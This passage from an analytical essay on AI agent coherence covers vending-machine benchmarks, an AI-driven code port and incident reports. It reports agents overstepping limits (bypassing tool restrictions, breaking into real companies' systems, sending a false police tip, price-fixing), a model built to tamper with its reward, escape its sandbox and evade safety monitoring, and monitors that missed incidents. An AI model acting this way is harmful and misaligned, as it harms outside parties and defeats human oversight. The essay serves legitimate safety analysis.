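The roles Bogdanov and colleagues assigned the agents support this reading. Agents playing a child mostly explained their choice by impulse, while those playing an older person mostly explained it by pros and cons. Some instructions told the agent that it craved marshmallows, so an agent that ate one early could have been playing its role faithfully rather than failing to stick to a goal. The experiment could not distinguish the two.

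## Failures and successes in real use

Most benchmarks give an agent a well-defined task that software can score. An agent that runs a shop, rewrites a large program or browses live websites has more chances to lose track of what it is doing or to do something nobody asked for. For the shops and the software project below, "coherent" means staying on task over a long run. For the incidents on live systems, it means pursuing one goal across different situations, and it is hard to tell whether that goal was the model's own.

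### Running a shop

In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), language models ran a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500 and paid a fee of $2 a day. It had to find suppliers, order goods by email, set prices and send a second agent to stock the machine. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages, and the score for a run was the agent's net worth at the end, including unsold stock.

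| Operator | Average final net worth | Worst run | Days until sales stopped (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 |
| One human, one run | $844 | $844 | 67 (end of the run) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 |

Runs of the same model differed more than the averages show. Sonnet made money in only three of its five runs, so those three must have averaged at least $3,360. In its best run, it tracked daily sales and worked out that weekends were busier, which the human player missed. In its shortest run, it declared the business closed after failing to stock the machine, mistook the continuing $2 fee for theft, and tried to report it to the FBI.

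The failures usually began when a supplier's email gave a delivery date and the agent assumed that the goods had arrived by that morning, although they might come later in the day. Restocking then failed. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but the agents reacted in many other ways. An o3-mini agent typed its commands as ordinary text instead of issuing them for about 1,300 messages. A Gemini 1.5 Pro agent concluded that it was out of money when it still had about half its starting balance. Because the first mistake was systematic and the reactions to it varied, a researcher could call these failures repeatable or erratic depending on which of the two they recorded.

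Full memory doesn't explain the breakdowns. Each agent could see only its last 30,000 tokens, but Sonnet's sales stopped an average of 51 days after it reached that limit, and Haiku's stopped an average of 24 days before it did. Backlund and Petersson also found that GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory.

A more likely explanation, though the researchers didn't test it, is that the agents continued the crisis in their own history, just as models that saw wrong sums in their history went on to make more. Haiku wrongly believed that a supplier had kept its money. It gave 30 days' notice of legal action, then kept shortening the notice until it reached one second. A Gemini 2.0 Flash agent that had given up started to narrate its own despair as fiction. In the story, the agent listlessly checked its email and noticed that a delivery had come after its failed attempt to restock. It then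 restocked the machine and made some sales.

Another experiment counts against the idea that these agents were pursuing profit. When Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee, GPT-4o mini sold no more than before. It seemed to get stuck waiting for the next day, as if the fee had been prompting it to act.

Anthropic tried something similar with real goods in 2025. In Project Vend, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month and lost money. It sold metal cubes below cost, let staff talk it into discounts, and once told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blazer. In a second phase, newer models mostly stopped losing money, though staff could still talk them into bad deals. The newer models also had better tools and stricter procedures, so the change of model explains only part of the improvement.

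The tests have become harder since then. According to *AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark of the same kind, Vending-Bench 2 simulates a whole year and has a version in which several agents compete. The failures are changing too. Anthropic reports that in one business evaluation its model Claude Fable 5 found reasons to take part in price-fixing, although it had earlier described the practice as unethical. Fixing prices takes a good understanding of the business, so the model was competent at its assigned task but used means that the developers didn't want.

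### Half a million lines in eleven days

Bun is a widely used set of tools for running and packaging JavaScript programs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), written by Bun's creator, describes how Claude translated Bun's roughly 535,000 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days under one engineer's supervision.

That comes to about 48,600 lines a day. Reading them at one line per second would take thirteen and a half hours, so Sumner can't have checked most of the work line by line. He steered it by deciding to leave Zig, because he was tired of worrying about crashes, and by setting up the process, which included trial runs and reviews meant to find faults in the work. The developer Simon Willison (2026) calls this process "extremely sophisticated".

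The Rust port seems to have worked in practice. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has used the Rust version of Bun since June 17, 2026. Sumner writes that it starts 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". Willison found the version number of an unreleased Bun version in his own copy of Claude Code, which confirms that Anthropic had shipped it. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he isn't a neutral source, but a badly broken port would have been hard to hide from Claude Code's users.

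The port is the clearest example here of competence at the assigned task. The task also suits agents. The old program defines the right behaviour for every part of the new one, so an agent can find its mistakes quickly and an engineer can divide the work into pieces. That makes the port more like many medium-sized tasks than one 11-day task, so it isn't evidence that any single agent stayed on track for that long. Even so, it shows that random errors need not accumulate over half a million lines if something keeps catching them.

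### Past a restriction on live websites

An agent that runs into a restriction can stop, ask or look for a way round. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models that took unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The report sorts the actions into four groups:

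- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- reaching data that normally required an access token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get round limits on the model's own tool for fetching pages

Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Anthropic judged the impact of these actions minimal and has since restricted some types of internet access for its models during testing.

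An agent that gets around a limit on its fetching tool is goal-directed in the sense used in this debate, because it finds a new route when the first is blocked. But it is still trying to fetch a page it needs for its work. We can explain this kind of case without assuming that the model has a goal of its own, and the simplest reading is that it pursued the assigned task too hard.

The best-known case of a submitted form looks different. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages when it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, according to Prokerala, and left the name and contact fields empty. Fortune's report mentions no obstacle the model had to overcome and nothing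 it stood to gain. The model had to come up with a plausible use for a form, and it wrote what a witness might write. Of the outcomes listed at the start, this best fits "competent but erratic", because the model predicted text skillfully but failed to treat the page as real.

### Changing the evidence to test for a motive

The most serious incidents came from cybersecurity exercises. In September 2026 Anthropic analysed four incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems. In each exercise, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left the model connected. None of the instructions said which systems were off limits. The models were able to keep working for long periods, with runs lasting between 10 and 34 hours.

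Anthropic at first said the incidents happened because the models believed they were in a simulation. It based this on the models' repeated statements that they were in one. It withdrew the explanation in September and said it should not have relied on those statements. Its researchers now also change the evidence a model sees at some point in the transcript, rerun the model from there, and check whether its actions change.

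| Model | What it did | What happened in the reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a harmful software package and used the results to get into a company's database | Clearer signs of a real internet made little difference, and only unambiguous evidence made it stop |
| An internal research model | Broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it realized they were real | It usually carried on |
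| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target | It attacked significantly less often when there were clues that nobody had authorized it |

The behavior fits a model that acts as if its aim is to finish the exercise and interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Anthropic calls these two faults recklessness and biased reasoning. A model trying to damage companies for its own reasons would have had no reason to stop on learning that the company was real or that it lacked permission, while one that gave proper weight to the harm would have stopped much sooner. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to conceal evidence, and some of the models tried to abandon the exercise.

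Mythos 5 was more likely to acknowledge that it might have caused harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answer, which makes its other answers harder to trust. Anthropic has also published simulated case studies in which a model acted against a user's instructions for a reason of its own, such as protecting another model.

In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, that model repeated its reckless behaviour, taking a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. If a harmless run counts as a pass, error-incoherence is 0.2 for Mythos 5 and 0.7 for the other two, only because they misbehave less often. The newer models also took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

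The closest thing to a system that competently pursues a goal other than the intended one is a model that Anthropic built on purpose. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes training this model on 80 real RL environments in which it was possible to cheat. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox (the closed-off system meant to contain it), tampered with its own reward function and repeatedly tried to get round safety monitoring so that it could cheat on a task. Anthropic's public models did nothing as severe in the cybersecurity simulations. The behaviour resembles the reward-seeking that other researchers found in o3, but is much stronger. RL with faulty scoring can produce such behaviour, and ordinary training also has such faults. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems that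 included cheating and broken tasks.

### The runs nobody writes about

Incidents and successes both become public because they are striking. An engineer whose port failed after 11 days, for example, would be less likely to write about it. Determining what is typical requires knowing how many runs had no incident, and that number is rarely available.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the UK AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards off and internet access deliberately on. The model took actions outside the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. With so few runs, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 11% to 35%.

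The September incidents give very different rates depending on which transcripts are counted. Three of the four incidents, involving six runs, came from a search of about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic thought the model could have reached the internet. That is a rate of one run in 23,500. A later search of 481 million transcripts of every kind found no other incidents as severe. All four incidents involved seven runs, so the rate in that search is one in 69 million. These rates and the UK figure can't all describe a general tendency of the models. The UK figure includes milder actions, and most of the 481 million transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to act this way, since only 9.2 million were suspicious enough for a second look. Claude also did that second look, and may have missed cases.

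The test setting also affects how agents behave. Anthropic notes that cybersecurity tests favour persistence and creative ways round obstacles, and that evaluators run them thousands of times. When a target is offline or a task has no solution, agents often look for another way to finish. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that each exercise is solvable, and to write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". An agent may discover that the latter statement is false, and it does not prohibit using the internet.

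### An outside judgement

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) distinguishes pervasive misalignment from misalignment that depends on context. The pervasive kind is close to what most people in this debate fear, a model that pursues a wrong goal across situations. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models have a severe, undetected form of this. Its reasons include experience with earlier models, what is known about the training, and tests of the models' behaviour.

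Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but removed nothing from it.

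Their reason for agreeing is little evidence of which goals training produces, and it will become weaker as models improve. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains more broadly that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Cotra adds that it is hard to tell whether models do well on alignment benchmarks only because training taught them to.

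Better monitoring would help, but a monitor that reads a model's reasoning can make the same mistake Anthropic made in July. When Anthropic tested several monitors on the transcripts of its incidents, the new ones that can block an action as it happens reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Another, which reviews the model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to treat the incident as a simulation.
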